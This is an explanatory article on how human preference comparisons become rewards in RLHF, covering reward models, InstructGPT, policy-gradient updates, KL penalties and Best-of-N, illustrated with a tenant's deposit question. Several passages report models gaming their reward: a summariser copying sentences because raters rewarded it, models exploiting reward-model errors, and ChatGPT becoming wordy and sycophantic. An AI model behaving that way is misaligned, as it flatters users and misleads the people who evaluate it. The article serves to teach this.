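# How human preference judgements train AI models, and why a high reward is not the same as a good outcome

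## What is preference training, and why is it used?

Preference training adjusts an AI model using people's comparisons of its answers. A person reads two responses to the same request and marks one as better. Developers collect thousands of these judgements and train the model to write more responses like the ones people chose. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In reinforcement learning, the model's outputs are given a numerical score, called the reward, and the model is adjusted to produce outputs that score higher. Papers call the people who compare answers labellers, annotators or trainers. Here, "rater" covers all of them, as well as ordinary users whose clicks are used in training.

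### From raw text to a chatbot

A language model assigns probabilities to text. At each position, it gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary some probability of coming next. The probability of a whole response, given the prompt, is the product of its tokens' probabilities. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) defines its model this way and treats it as a "policy", the reinforcement-learning word for a rule that says how likely each possible action is. Software generates a response by drawing tokens one at a time from these probabilities, so the same prompt can produce quite different responses. All the training described below moves probability from some responses to others.

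Developers first pretrain a model by adjusting it to predict each next token in an enormous body of text. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) reports more than ten trillion tokens of training text for Claude Opus 5, which the company released in July 2026. A pretrained model has learned a great deal, but it has no particular habit of answering questions. Given a question, it may continue with three more, since many web pages contain lists of questions. It also doesn't reliably stick to the facts it is given. When Ziegler and colleagues had a pretrained model summarize texts from two collections and checked 30 summaries from each, only 6 of each 30 contained nothing beyond what the source text supported.

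The second stage is fine-tuning on example answers. For ChatGPT, human trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant (OpenAI, 2022). The model is still trained to predict the next token, but on different text. After this stage, it behaves like an assistant.

Developers don't rely only on writing more and better examples because training a model to imitate them has several faults. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes three. The training objective doesn't distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing a different synonym, because both depart from the human text. It also pushes the model to imitate every example, including the poor ones. And a model trained only to continue human writing has to continue its own writing once in use, where one odd sentence can lead to another. OpenAI's launch post for ChatGPT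 added a fourth fault, which is that the ideal answer depends on what the model knows, but the example reflects what the trainer knows. When a trainer confidently writes an answer that the model doesn't know, the model can copy only the confident tone.

So developers add a third stage, in which people judge answers that the model itself has written.

### One question, two answers

Suppose a tenant asks the fine-tuned model, "My landlord is keeping my deposit because the carpet is worn. Can he do that?" The model generates two responses. The careful one explains that in many places a landlord can't charge for ordinary wear, that the lease and local law matter, and that the tenant should ask for an itemised list of deductions. The blunt one says the landlord is breaking the law and tells the tenant to demand the full deposit back today.

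A rater following the developer's written instructions picks the careful answer. The developer stores the prompt with the careful answer marked as preferred and the blunt answer marked as rejected. This record is called a preference comparison, and in its basic form it doesn't include the reason for the choice.

Next, the developer trains a second model, the reward model, on this comparison and many thousands of others. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, and training adjusts it until the preferred answers tend to get higher numbers than the rejected ones. It stands in for the raters, who could not judge responses as fast as the language model generates them. Ziegler and colleagues had at most 60,000 human judgements, while their language model generated two million responses during training.

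The language model then writes new answers to the tenant's question and many other prompts. The reward model scores each answer, and the training algorithm raises the probability of high-scoring answers and lowers that of low-scoring ones. A penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from the reference model, a copy the developer saved before this stage. After training, a tenant who asks about a worn carpet is more likely to get something like the careful answer. Someone who asks about unpaid wages or a broken boiler may also be more likely to get a careful answer, even though no rater saw those questions.

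Luck plays a part because the careful answer differed from the blunt one in several ways: it was more accurate, longer and calmer, and it gave the tenant a task. One comparison can't show which of these features raters were responding to, so training the reward model to separate them takes thousands of others. Developers often repeat the cycle by having raters compare the changed model's answers and retraining on the larger set of comparisons. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a later method, trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

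### Why developers turned to comparisons

Nobody can write a formula for a good answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the same problem for a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. A programmer can write a rule that roughly captures the task in terms of the robot's sensors, but the robot will often satisfy the rule without doing what the programmer wanted.

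Researchers did have formulas for scoring text, but the formulas did badly. ROUGE, a standard measure for summaries, counts how many words and phrases a summary shares with one that a human wrote. Stiennon and colleagues generated batches of summaries with a model, then selected the best of each batch, once by ROUGE and once by a reward model trained on human comparisons. People preferred the summaries chosen with the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues wanted a model to continue passages from novels cheerfully. They trained one version using a classifier that recognised positive Amazon reviews as the reward, and another using a reward model built from 5,000 human comparisons. Raters preferred the version trained on human comparisons in 77% of cases, presumably because a happy scene in a novel has little in common with a positive product review.

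Demonstrations are an alternative to formulas, but they require someone who can do the task. Christiano and colleagues had in mind robots with many joints and very non-human bodies, which people struggle to control by hand. For text, writing good demonstrations takes expertise and time. Lambert, in his book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the usual intuition that it is far easier, for both people and AI models, to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good one.

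Ziegler and colleagues asked raters for marks out of ten in an early version, but gave it up. Two conscientious raters would use the scale differently, so one person's 6 was another's 8, a problem comparisons avoid because raters don't have to agree on what each score means. Scores also drifted during training, as raters got used to a changing model. If most scores were 7 or 8, a lazy worker could answer 7 every time and still pass the quality checks. Christiano and colleagues likewise found that people compared more consistently than they scored.

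Comparisons have drawbacks. They only rank answers against each other, so the preferred answer need not be correct, as Lambert stresses. If the model had given the tenant two wrong answers, the rater would still have picked the less bad one, and training would have pushed the model towards it. People also disagree. When Ziegler and his co-authors, who had designed the task together, each chose the best of four responses, two of them made the same choice only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

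### From backflips to ChatGPT

Researchers had experimented with human ratings and rankings for years before 2017, when Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed that the approach could work with modern neural networks and a manageable amount of human effort. Their raters watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and chose the better clip. Most choices took three to five seconds. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the system did, and the reward model scored the rest. On a set of standard robot-movement tasks, the system nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward after 700 comparisons. Results on Atari games were weaker, and in Qbert the system trained on human feedback never got past the first level.

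In the best-known result, a simple simulated robot learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat it from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) adds that the robot meanwhile built up about 70 hours of simulated practice. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula for a backflip by hand, but the robot trained on it flipped much less gracefully. Safety was part of the motive from the start. DeepMind (2017) presented the method as a way to avoid specifying a goal in advance, since a goal that is even slightly wrong could lead to dangerous behaviour.

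A backflip is hard to specify, but anyone can recognise one in two seconds. A good answer to the tenant's question is hard to judge as well as hard to specify.

Ziegler and colleagues applied preference training to GPT-2, a language model with 774 million adjustable numbers, or parameters. It worked well for style. After 5,000 comparisons, people preferred the trained model's continuations to the original's 86% of the time. But after 60,000 comparisons on summaries, the model was copying whole sentences from the source. Raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles, which worried the researchers. Their explanation was that copying is quick to check, so a rater in a hurry could reward it. Copied sentences are usually true, and 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries were accurate, but copying wasn't what the researchers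 had meant by a good summary.

An accident in the same project shows how completely the reward determines what a model learns. A coding error reversed the sign of the reward, and also reversed the penalty in a way that kept the model's English fluent. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, which the error turned into high rewards. While the researchers slept, the model learned to write only sexually explicit text, whatever the prompt.

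Stiennon and colleagues thought the raters' work was the weak point and tried to improve it. They sent comparisons out in large batches, gave detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and told raters how they were doing. Raters then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%). On Reddit posts, people preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on these comparisons to the human-written originals 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained only on examples. The models trained on comparisons wrote longer summaries, and length explained about a third of the gap between the two kinds of training in a 6.7-billion-parameter model.

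OpenAI then moved from summaries to instructions of every kind with InstructGPT, and in November 2022 it released ChatGPT, which it had trained in nearly the same way. Trainers ranked alternative answers, a reward model learned from the rankings, and OpenAI repeated the process several times. OpenAI acknowledged in the launch post that there was "no source of truth" during reinforcement learning, and that the chatbot was wordy because trainers preferred long answers that looked thorough.

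### Preference training in 2026

Preferences are now one source of reward among several. Others include automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), written after the company withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too eager to please, describes how the company trains its models. OpenAI starts with a pretrained model, fine-tunes it on ideal responses written by people or existing models, and then runs reinforcement learning with many reward signals at once. These signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with the company's written rules and popular with users. The weight given to each signal shapes the final model.

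Developers still use human judgement to train models. Anthropic writes in its system card for Claude Opus 5 that it engages workers through data platforms for tasks including "preference selection", and that after pretraining it trains the model towards the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution. Its summary of the training content lists preference data used during reinforcement learning, text generated by other AI models, and conversations from users who allow it or send explicit feedback. OpenAI likewise lists material from users and human trainers among the data for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, and says it trains its reasoning models through reinforcement learning.

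Lambert writes that outsiders don't know how much the latest models rely on human judgements and how much on AI ones, and that as of 2026 nobody has released an open model together with all of its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. This is partly because a small contract with a data supplier costs around half a million dollars, so many newer teams have AI models make the comparisons instead of human raters.

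### Reward, preference, approval and outcome

The tenant's question brings in four things that are easy to run together.

The reward is the number that training assigns to an answer, and it is the only one of the four that the training algorithm uses. A rater's preference is the choice that a particular person makes under instructions, perhaps in a minute or two, with no deposit of their own at stake and probably without looking up the law. The reward model estimates that choice and can get it wrong.

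What the user wants at the moment can also differ from a good outcome. An angry tenant may well enjoy the blunt answer more and give it a thumbs-up. But the outcome depends on whether the answer is true under the law where the tenant lives, whether it helps the tenant recover money that is really owed, and whether it is fair to the landlord, who isn't in the conversation and may have a decent claim if the carpet has burns in it. An answer can meet some of these conditions and fail others, as when it is true but useless, or very useful to the tenant but unfair to the landlord.

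Preference training uses the reward as a proxy for the rater's choice, and the rater's choice as a proxy for a good outcome. Either proxy can fail while the other works. In the case of the copying summariser, the reward model correctly predicted what raters preferred, but their preferences were a poor guide to which summaries were good. OpenAI uses a longer list of signals to try to measure correctness and safety separately from popularity. But once a developer weights several signals against one another, a high score for popularity can offset a low one for correctness. Anthropic acknowledges in its constitution that flawed specifications or training methods may leave its models with mistaken beliefs or bad values, possibly without the models being aware of it.

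Measuring the gap between reward and outcome also requires someone to choose a standard for a good outcome. Stiennon and colleagues stated openly that they used their own judgement of how faithfully a summary conveyed a post to a reader who couldn't see it. That standard is hard to object to for a Reddit post, but standards can be harder to agree on elsewhere. In a dispute between a tenant and a landlord, for example, the two might still disagree about what was fair even if a court settled the legal question.

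## How do comparisons between answers become a reward?

A preference comparison records only that one answer beat another. Reinforcement learning needs a number for every answer, including answers nobody has compared. Most reward models turn comparisons into numbers using a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, in a paper on ranking things from paired comparisons. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) write in *Diffusion Reward Models* that the formula still underlies one of the two dominant designs for reward models. In the other design, a language model writes out a judgement of the answers.

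### The Bradley-Terry model

Bradley and Terry gave each item a hidden strength, which is a positive number. The probability that A beats B is A's share of their combined strength, so an item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. Lambert explains that developers usually work with the natural logarithm of the strength, which can be any number, positive or negative. That logarithm is the reward. If d is the reward of A minus the reward of B, the formula becomes:

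P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. As the gap between two rewards grows, the answer with the higher reward wins more often.

Suppose 75% of raters prefer the careful answer to the tenant's question over the blunt one. The odds are three to one, and the gap in reward is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln 3, or about 1.10. The formula gives 75% whether the careful answer scores 1.10 and the blunt one 0, or the careful answer scores 5.10 and the blunt one 4.

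Gaps also add up. If the blunt answer beats a third, rude answer 75% of the time, then the careful answer leads the rude one by 2.20, and the formula predicts that it will win 90% of the time. It is convenient that no rater has to compare those two, but the prediction relies on a strong assumption about how people choose.

### How one comparison moves two scores

A reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model. The developer removes the last layer, which produces probabilities for the next token, and adds one that outputs a single number for the whole prompt and answer. At first the numbers mean nothing. Training improves them by reducing a loss, a measure of how badly the model predicted the rater's choice:

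loss = −ln P(preferred beats rejected) = ln(1 + e⁻ᵈ)

Here d is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. Logistic regression is the standard statistical method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes.

| Score gap (preferred minus rejected) | Predicted chance of the rater's actual choice | Loss | Push on each score |
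|---|---|---|---|
| −1.10 | 25% | 1.39 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1.10 | 75% | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 2.20 | 90% | 0.11 | 0.10 |

The last column is the slope of the loss, which equals the probability the reward model gave to the wrong outcome. It pushes the preferred answer's score up and the rejected answer's down by the same amount. The correction is therefore large when the prediction was badly wrong and very small when it was confident and correct.

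Suppose an untrained reward model gives the careful answer 0.2 and the blunt one 0.8. The gap is −0.6, so the model assigns a 35% probability to the rater's choice, the careful answer, and the push is 0.65. If each score moves by half the push, this one comparison reverses their order, with the careful answer rising to about 0.52 and the blunt one falling to about 0.48.

In a real network, the scores can't move independently like this, because training changes parameters that the network uses for every answer. A comparison between answers about a carpet can therefore change the score of an answer about a broken boiler, sometimes for the wrong reason.

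If three raters choose the careful answer and one chooses the blunt one, the three upward pushes on the score gap balance the single downward push when the gap reaches 1.10, where the predicted probability is 75%. With only one vote, there is no balance point, because the loss keeps falling as long as the gap widens. The many other comparisons and a short training run limit the scores. Lambert writes that developers most commonly go through the data just once to avoid overfitting, which means fitting quirks of the training examples that don't carry over to new ones.

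### InstructGPT

OpenAI's InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, is the best-documented early case of this method on general requests. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues describe hiring about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. They screened candidates on, among other things, how often they agreed with the researchers' own rankings and how well they answered sensitive prompts.

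The reward model's training set had about 33,000 prompts. Customers trying out earlier versions of the model wrote four-fifths of them, and the contractors wrote the rest. For each prompt, a rater ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. Ranking four answers yields six pairs and ranking nine yields 36, so this is a much faster way to collect comparisons than showing two answers at a time. But the same answers appear in many of the pairs from one ranking, and when the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together and averaging their losses.

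OpenAI changed its instructions to raters during the project. While they were producing training data, it told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations it reversed the order, because truthfulness and harmlessness were "what we really care about". Raters could then still favour a much more helpful answer that was slightly less truthful, but not in high-stakes areas such as medical or legal advice. The tenant is asking for legal advice. Under the training instructions, a rater might have picked the blunt answer because it gave the tenant a plan, but under the evaluation instructions might have marked it down for overstating the law. The same two answers would then train the reward model to prefer a different one, depending on which instructions the rater followed.

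Raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. To test reward models on raters they had not learned from, the researchers split the raters into five groups and trained on four at a time. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by raters in the training groups and 69.6% of choices by raters in the group left out. A reward model therefore predicted a rater's choice about as well as another rater's choice did.

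Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. New raters who had produced none of the training data also preferred InstructGPT's answers, at about the same rate. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model, which was the same size as GPT-3, 85% of the time, but this fell to 71% when the researchers gave GPT-3 a prompt with examples of following instructions. Some of the advantage therefore came from setting the model up to follow instructions. InstructGPT had also learned from human-written answers before it was trained on the reward, and a model trained only on those answers also beat the prompted GPT-3.

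The preferred InstructGPT models also made things up less often. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, they did so 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. But on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model was slightly less truthful than a GPT-3 model of the same size, even though raters liked its answers much more.

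### What a single score leaves out

A reward has no natural zero. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to the tenant's question changes none of the predicted preferences, and *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that the shift can differ from prompt to prompt. A score of 2 therefore means only that an answer is better than another answer to the same question that scored 1, not that it is good. Ouyang and colleagues had to choose a zero, so they shifted the scores to make the contractors' own example answers average 0.

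Developers also tend to discard how strongly a rater preferred one answer. Lambert writes that Anthropic, in its early work, let raters mark preferences on an eight-point scale but then reduced each mark to a choice of one answer. For Llama 2, Meta tried to keep the information by requiring a bigger gap between the two answers' scores when the preference was stronger. It dropped the idea in Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

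A comparison also doesn't record why the rater preferred an answer. InstructGPT, when asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, answered that nobody could accurately predict the result, and listed factors such as the cannonball's weight. Ouyang and colleagues had told raters to reward humility about the limits of the model's knowledge. They suspected that this led raters to favour hedged answers, and that the reward model then learned to reward hedging. A rater may prefer a cautious answer because the question is hard, but training can end up rewarding caution on easy questions too.

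A 75% vote can come from very different groups of people. Every rater might find the tenant's two answers close and pick the careful one three times in four, or three-quarters might be certain that it is better and the rest equally certain that it is worse. The gap is 1.10 in both cases. Collecting several votes on each pair would reveal the disagreement, but to save money, most of InstructGPT's comparisons were each labelled by only one contractor. Disagreement is common: Wang and colleagues cite agreement of only about 63% on an Anthropic dataset. Their reward model outputs a range of possible scores for each answer, and when they compared it with repeated human ratings, the range had more separate peaks where people disagreed more. For ordinary reinforcement learning, though, they average the range into one number. Deciding whose view should win when people disagree is also a question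 of fairness.

Accuracy, tone, length and safety all go into the same score, so a charming answer with an error can score as high as a dull but accurate one. Some reward models predict several qualities separately. Wang and colleagues trained one version of their model on 569,000 examples that together included ratings for 19 attributes, such as helpfulness and coherence. Separate scores make trade-offs easier to see, but someone still has to combine them before reinforcement learning can use them.

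Finally, the model assumes that all preferences fit on one consistent scale. Suppose one rater ranks three answers A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each rater is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can put A above B, B above C and C above A. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry model gives all three answers the same score, so it predicts a 50% chance of either answer winning in every pair, although two-thirds of the raters preferred the same one.

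Sun and Shen (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model doesn't need to recover how strongly people prefer one answer to another, as long as it puts the answers in the right order. They show that ordinary yes-or-no classifiers can also learn this order. Their argument is reasonable when the reward is used only to pick the best of several finished answers, but it is weaker for reinforcement learning, where the size of the gaps between rewards also matters.

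### How accurately do reward models predict people's choices?

The usual test of a reward model is whether it gives the highest score to the answer already marked as best. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a demanding version of this test with 1,865 prompts, most of them written by real chatbot users. In most of the test, the reward model must pick the one good answer among four, so guessing would score 25%. The best model tested, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1%. It scored 98.4% at spotting off-topic answers and 96.7% on safety, but 77.6% on mathematics and 66.3% on following precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter "u".

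Malik and colleagues chose questions where one answer is objectively better, and they checked many of the labels with software or other AI models, so these figures don't measure agreement with human taste. Scores are much lower on people's actual choices. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) introduced a benchmark called PPE, part of which tests reward models on human votes between two answers, where guessing would score 50%. Five open reward models scored between 57% and 64% on that part in *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026), and the language model Qwen3-14B, acting as a judge, scored 65.2% in *R-Align* (2026).

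Those numbers fall short of 100% partly because people disagree, and a reward model that gives each answer a single score for everyone cannot match them all. If two raters agree 72.6% of the time, as InstructGPT's did, then even a model that always predicted the majority's choice would match an individual rater at most about 84% of the time. With 63% agreement, the ceiling falls to about 75%.

Predicting what a particular person wants is a separate task that is also hard. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), no model scored above 76% in any of the three subject areas, and larger models weren't reliably better. One 7-billion-parameter reward model beat a 20-billion-parameter model from the same family in all three areas.

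### Does a more accurate reward model train a better model?

How well a reward model's benchmark score predicts its usefulness depends on how the developer uses the model. Malik and colleagues had a language model write 16 answers to each prompt in a range of standard tests, then had each of 113 reward models score the answers and kept the one it scored highest. Reward models with higher scores on the RewardBench 2 benchmark tended to select better answers, with a correlation of 0.87 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship).

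In reinforcement learning, the link between benchmark scores and results was much weaker. The researchers trained the same language model with 17 different reward models. Very low benchmark scores predicted poor results, but reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced language models of similar quality. Some of the highest-scoring reward models produced poor language models because their developers had built them from a different starting model than the one being trained.

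Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also uses the distance between them. If a reward model ranks ten of the language model's answers perfectly but scores them all between 0.50 and 0.52, the training algorithm will barely favour the best answer over the worst. Razin and colleagues call the spread of scores across the answers the language model is likely to write the "reward variance". They proved that when it is low, training must be slow, however accurate the ranking. The minimum training time grows with the inverse cube root of the variance, so cutting the variance a thousandfold makes that minimum ten times longer.

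The researchers tested this with a language model of 2.8 billion parameters. A strong existing reward model served as the true human preference, so they could measure real improvement exactly. They trained five ordinary reward models, which correctly ranked 59% to 66% of pairs of the language model's own answers. They made a sixth by moving the true reward's scores closer together without changing their order. This sixth model was 100% accurate but had the lowest variance, even after the researchers put all the rewards on a common scale. The language model improved significantly more slowly with it than with less accurate reward models. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, one imperfect reward model worked better than the true reward.

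Accuracy still matters. The researchers built the flat but perfect reward model by hand, so the experiment shows that judging a reward model by accuracy alone can mislead, but not that it usually does. When they trained for longer with an imperfect reward model, true quality levelled off sooner and could start to fall. In a second experiment with publicly available reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the fastest rise in its own reward, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward didn't rise to match. Variance and accuracy together predicted real improvement better than either did alone. The best reward model also depended on the language model being trained, so no single leaderboard can rank reward models for every case.

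Later experiments support this. *R-Align* compared two AI judges with similar benchmark scores by using each to train the same 8-billion-parameter model. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but on independent tests the model kept improving with one judge while its performance collapsed with the other. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to make answers longer, while a 72-billion-parameter one kept their length much more stable and gave better results. Its developers concluded that such weaknesses mattered more than the RewardBench score.

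Better tests of reward models can help predict the quality of the models trained with them. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) points out that ordinary accuracy counts every wrong ranking as equally harmful, although some barely affect training and a few even help. Weighting mistakes by the harm they do usually predicted the trained model's quality better, but sometimes still weakly. It also matters that the test fits what the reward model will be used for. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) used 17 reward models to train a language model on prompts in several languages. Scores on a general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the results, while scores on a benchmark of cultural knowledge explained more than 60%. Malik and colleagues advise developers to take the training recipe of the top reward model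 on a leaderboard and apply it to their own model, rather than simply download that reward model.

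## How does the reward change which answers the model gives?

A reward model only scores answers. Improving them requires changing the language model's parameters, which reinforcement learning does in many small steps.

### One training step

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the model can give only three answers to the tenant's question about the worn carpet. It gives the blunt answer 50% of the time, a vague one ("it depends on your lease") 30% of the time and the careful one 20% of the time. The reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2 respectively.

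The software samples ten answers, of which five are blunt, three are vague and two are careful. Their average reward is 0.7. The software subtracts this average, called the baseline, from each reward to get the answer's advantage, which is −0.7 for a blunt answer, +0.3 for a vague one and +1.3 for a careful one.

To find out which parameters to change, the software computes a gradient for each answer. The gradient records, for every parameter, how fast the logarithm of the answer's probability would rise or fall if that parameter increased a little. The software then combines the ten gradients, weighting each by its answer's advantage:

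change in parameters = step size × average of (advantage × gradient of ln P(answer))

Researchers call this a policy gradient. Ronald Williams published the simplest version, REINFORCE, in 1992.

In a toy model with three parameters, one for each answer, an answer's probability is proportional to the exponential of its parameter. The updates from the ten answers add up to −3.5 for the blunt answer's parameter, +0.9 for the vague one's and +2.6 for the careful one's. Averaging over the ten and taking one step of size 1 lowers the blunt answer's probability from 0.50 to about 0.37, and raises the vague one's from 0.30 to about 0.35 and the careful one's from 0.20 to about 0.28. The average reward rises from 0.70 to 0.90.

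This step makes the vague answer more likely, even though it is mediocre, because its reward is above the average. Once the average reward passes 1, training will start to make the same answer less likely, even though its score hasn't changed.

Rewards have no natural zero, so every score could just as well be 10 higher. If they were, software without a baseline would push up the probability of every answer it sampled, including the blunt ones. Over enough samples these extra pushes would cancel out, since the probabilities must still add up to 1, but with ten samples they add a lot of noise. Lambert explains that subtracting a baseline from each score reduces this noise without changing the average direction of the update. One common variant uses the average score of the other answers to the same prompt, so an answer's own score doesn't affect its baseline.

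In these simple methods, every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If a careful answer opens with "Great question", training makes those two words more likely, along with the sentence about ordinary wear. If the phrase is equally common in good and bad answers, the increases and decreases roughly cancel over many batches, but if it appears mostly in high-scoring answers, the model learns to use it more often.

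### PPO and GRPO

Writing answers takes a lot of computing time, so developers like to take several training steps with each batch; Lambert gives one to four as common practice. But after the first step, the model differs slightly from the one that wrote the batch. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) handles this by tracking the ratio between each token's current probability and its probability when the model wrote it. Once the ratio has moved too far in the intended direction, PPO stops pushing that token's probability further. With a limit of 20%, for example, a token that has gone from a probability of 0.10 to 0.12 gets no further upward push from that batch. The ratios reset with each new batch, so this limits how fast the probabilities change but not how far they can move overall.

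PPO also trains a second network, which predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. These predictions serve as the baseline and let tokens in the same answer have different advantages.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), from researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek, doesn't use the second network. It samples a group of answers to each prompt, then calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread. In the tenant example, the advantages become about −0.90, +0.38 and +1.66. Because of the division, rewards between 0.50 and 0.52 can produce advantages as large as rewards spread from 0 to 2. This helps when the small differences are real, but it also amplifies differences that are only noise.

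### Reward minus a penalty for change

A model trained only to raise its reward may learn to exploit the reward model's errors, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model, the copy they saved before reward training. The full objective is to maximise:

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ reference model)

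The KL divergence is the average, over answers the new model writes, of ln(new probability / reference probability). It is zero when the two models are identical. If the new model always gave the careful answer, which the reference model gives 20% of the time, the divergence would be ln(1/0.2), or 1.61. With β = 1, the objective would be 2 − 1.61 = 0.39, which is worse than the 0.70 that the unchanged model gets. So at this β, the divergence penalty for always giving the highest-scoring answer is larger than the gain in reward.

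In practice the software estimates the penalty token by token. If the reference model gave a token a probability of 0.02 and the new model gives it 0.08, the penalty for that token is β × ln 4, or about 1.39β. The software usually adds the reward model's score only at the end of the answer.

The objective has an exact best solution:

new probability = reference probability × exp(reward/β) / Z

Z is the total of the reweighted probabilities, and dividing by it makes them add up to 1. *Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner* (2025) gives a short derivation. Writing each reward as β × ln exp(reward/β) lets the reward and the penalty combine into a single logarithm. The objective then becomes β ln Z minus β times the KL divergence between the new model and the reweighted probabilities. The new model affects only the second term. A KL divergence is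 never negative, so the best model matches the reweighted probabilities exactly.

For the tenant's three answers with β = 1, the multipliers are e⁰ = 1, e¹ = 2.72 and e² = 7.39. The products are 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48, which add up to 2.79. Dividing by that total gives probabilities of about 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53.

| | Blunt (reward 0) | Vague (reward 1) | Careful (reward 2) | Average reward | KL divergence |
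|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 |
| β = 2 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 1.03 | 0.08 |
| β = 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.32 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 1.76 | 0.92 |

A smaller β means stronger optimisation. The vague answer first gains a little and then loses, as it would over many training steps.

Only the differences between rewards matter here. If one answer's reward is higher than another's by d, its odds against the other are exp(d/β) times what they were under the reference model. This factor is large when β is small, but the reference model can favour the other answer by a much larger factor. An answer that is a million times less likely than another under the reference model needs a reward 13.8β higher to become equally likely.

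*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) presents the formula as a version of Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior belief and exp(reward/β) in place of the evidence. The formula is the same whether the reward comes from human preferences or an automatic check.

Real training only approximates this solution. Nobody can list and reweight every possible answer, so PPO and GRPO work from samples. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that the probability of a whole answer can be extremely small. If the old model almost never writes a particular excellent answer, that answer will probably never appear in a batch, so training can't reward it.

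Lambert reports that KL penalties have become less common as developers have moved to training on verifiable rewards, and that many teams training reasoning models now switch them off entirely. Without the penalty (β = 0), the ideal solution puts all the probability on the highest-scoring answer. The model then stays near its starting point only because the training steps are small and the developer stops training at some point.

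### Best-of-N

Developers can also use a reward model without changing the language model. In Best-of-N, the language model writes N answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score.

With N = 3, the tenant gets the blunt answer only if all three samples are blunt, which has a probability of 0.5³, or about 0.12. The tenant gets the careful answer if at least one sample is careful, which has a probability of 1 − 0.8³, or about 0.49. The average reward is 1.36 and the KL divergence is 0.36. Reweighting with β = 1 gives almost the same average reward, 1.35, with a slightly smaller divergence of 0.32.

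Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so multiplying every reward by 100 would not change which answer it picks. In the reweighting formula, that multiplication would have the same effect as dividing β by 100.

Researchers often calculate the KL divergence of Best-of-N as ln N − (N−1)/N. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that this formula gives only an upper limit, and the true divergence can be much lower. In one of the paper's examples, it levels off at ln 2, about 0.69, as N grows. The formula's value rises slowly, from 1.4 at N = 10 to 5.9 at N = 1,000, so each further increase in optimisation pressure requires many more samples. The paper also measures how often the selected answer beats an ordinary answer from the old model, and finds that Best-of-N comes close to the highest possible win rate for a given divergence.

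The drawback is that the model has to write N answers for every question. To avoid this, a developer can fine-tune the model on the highest-reward answers, a method called rejection sampling, so that it learns to write such answers on the first attempt.

### What else becomes more common?

Training raises the probability of whole answers, and every answer has many features besides the ones the developer cares about. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out exactly when training makes a feature more common.

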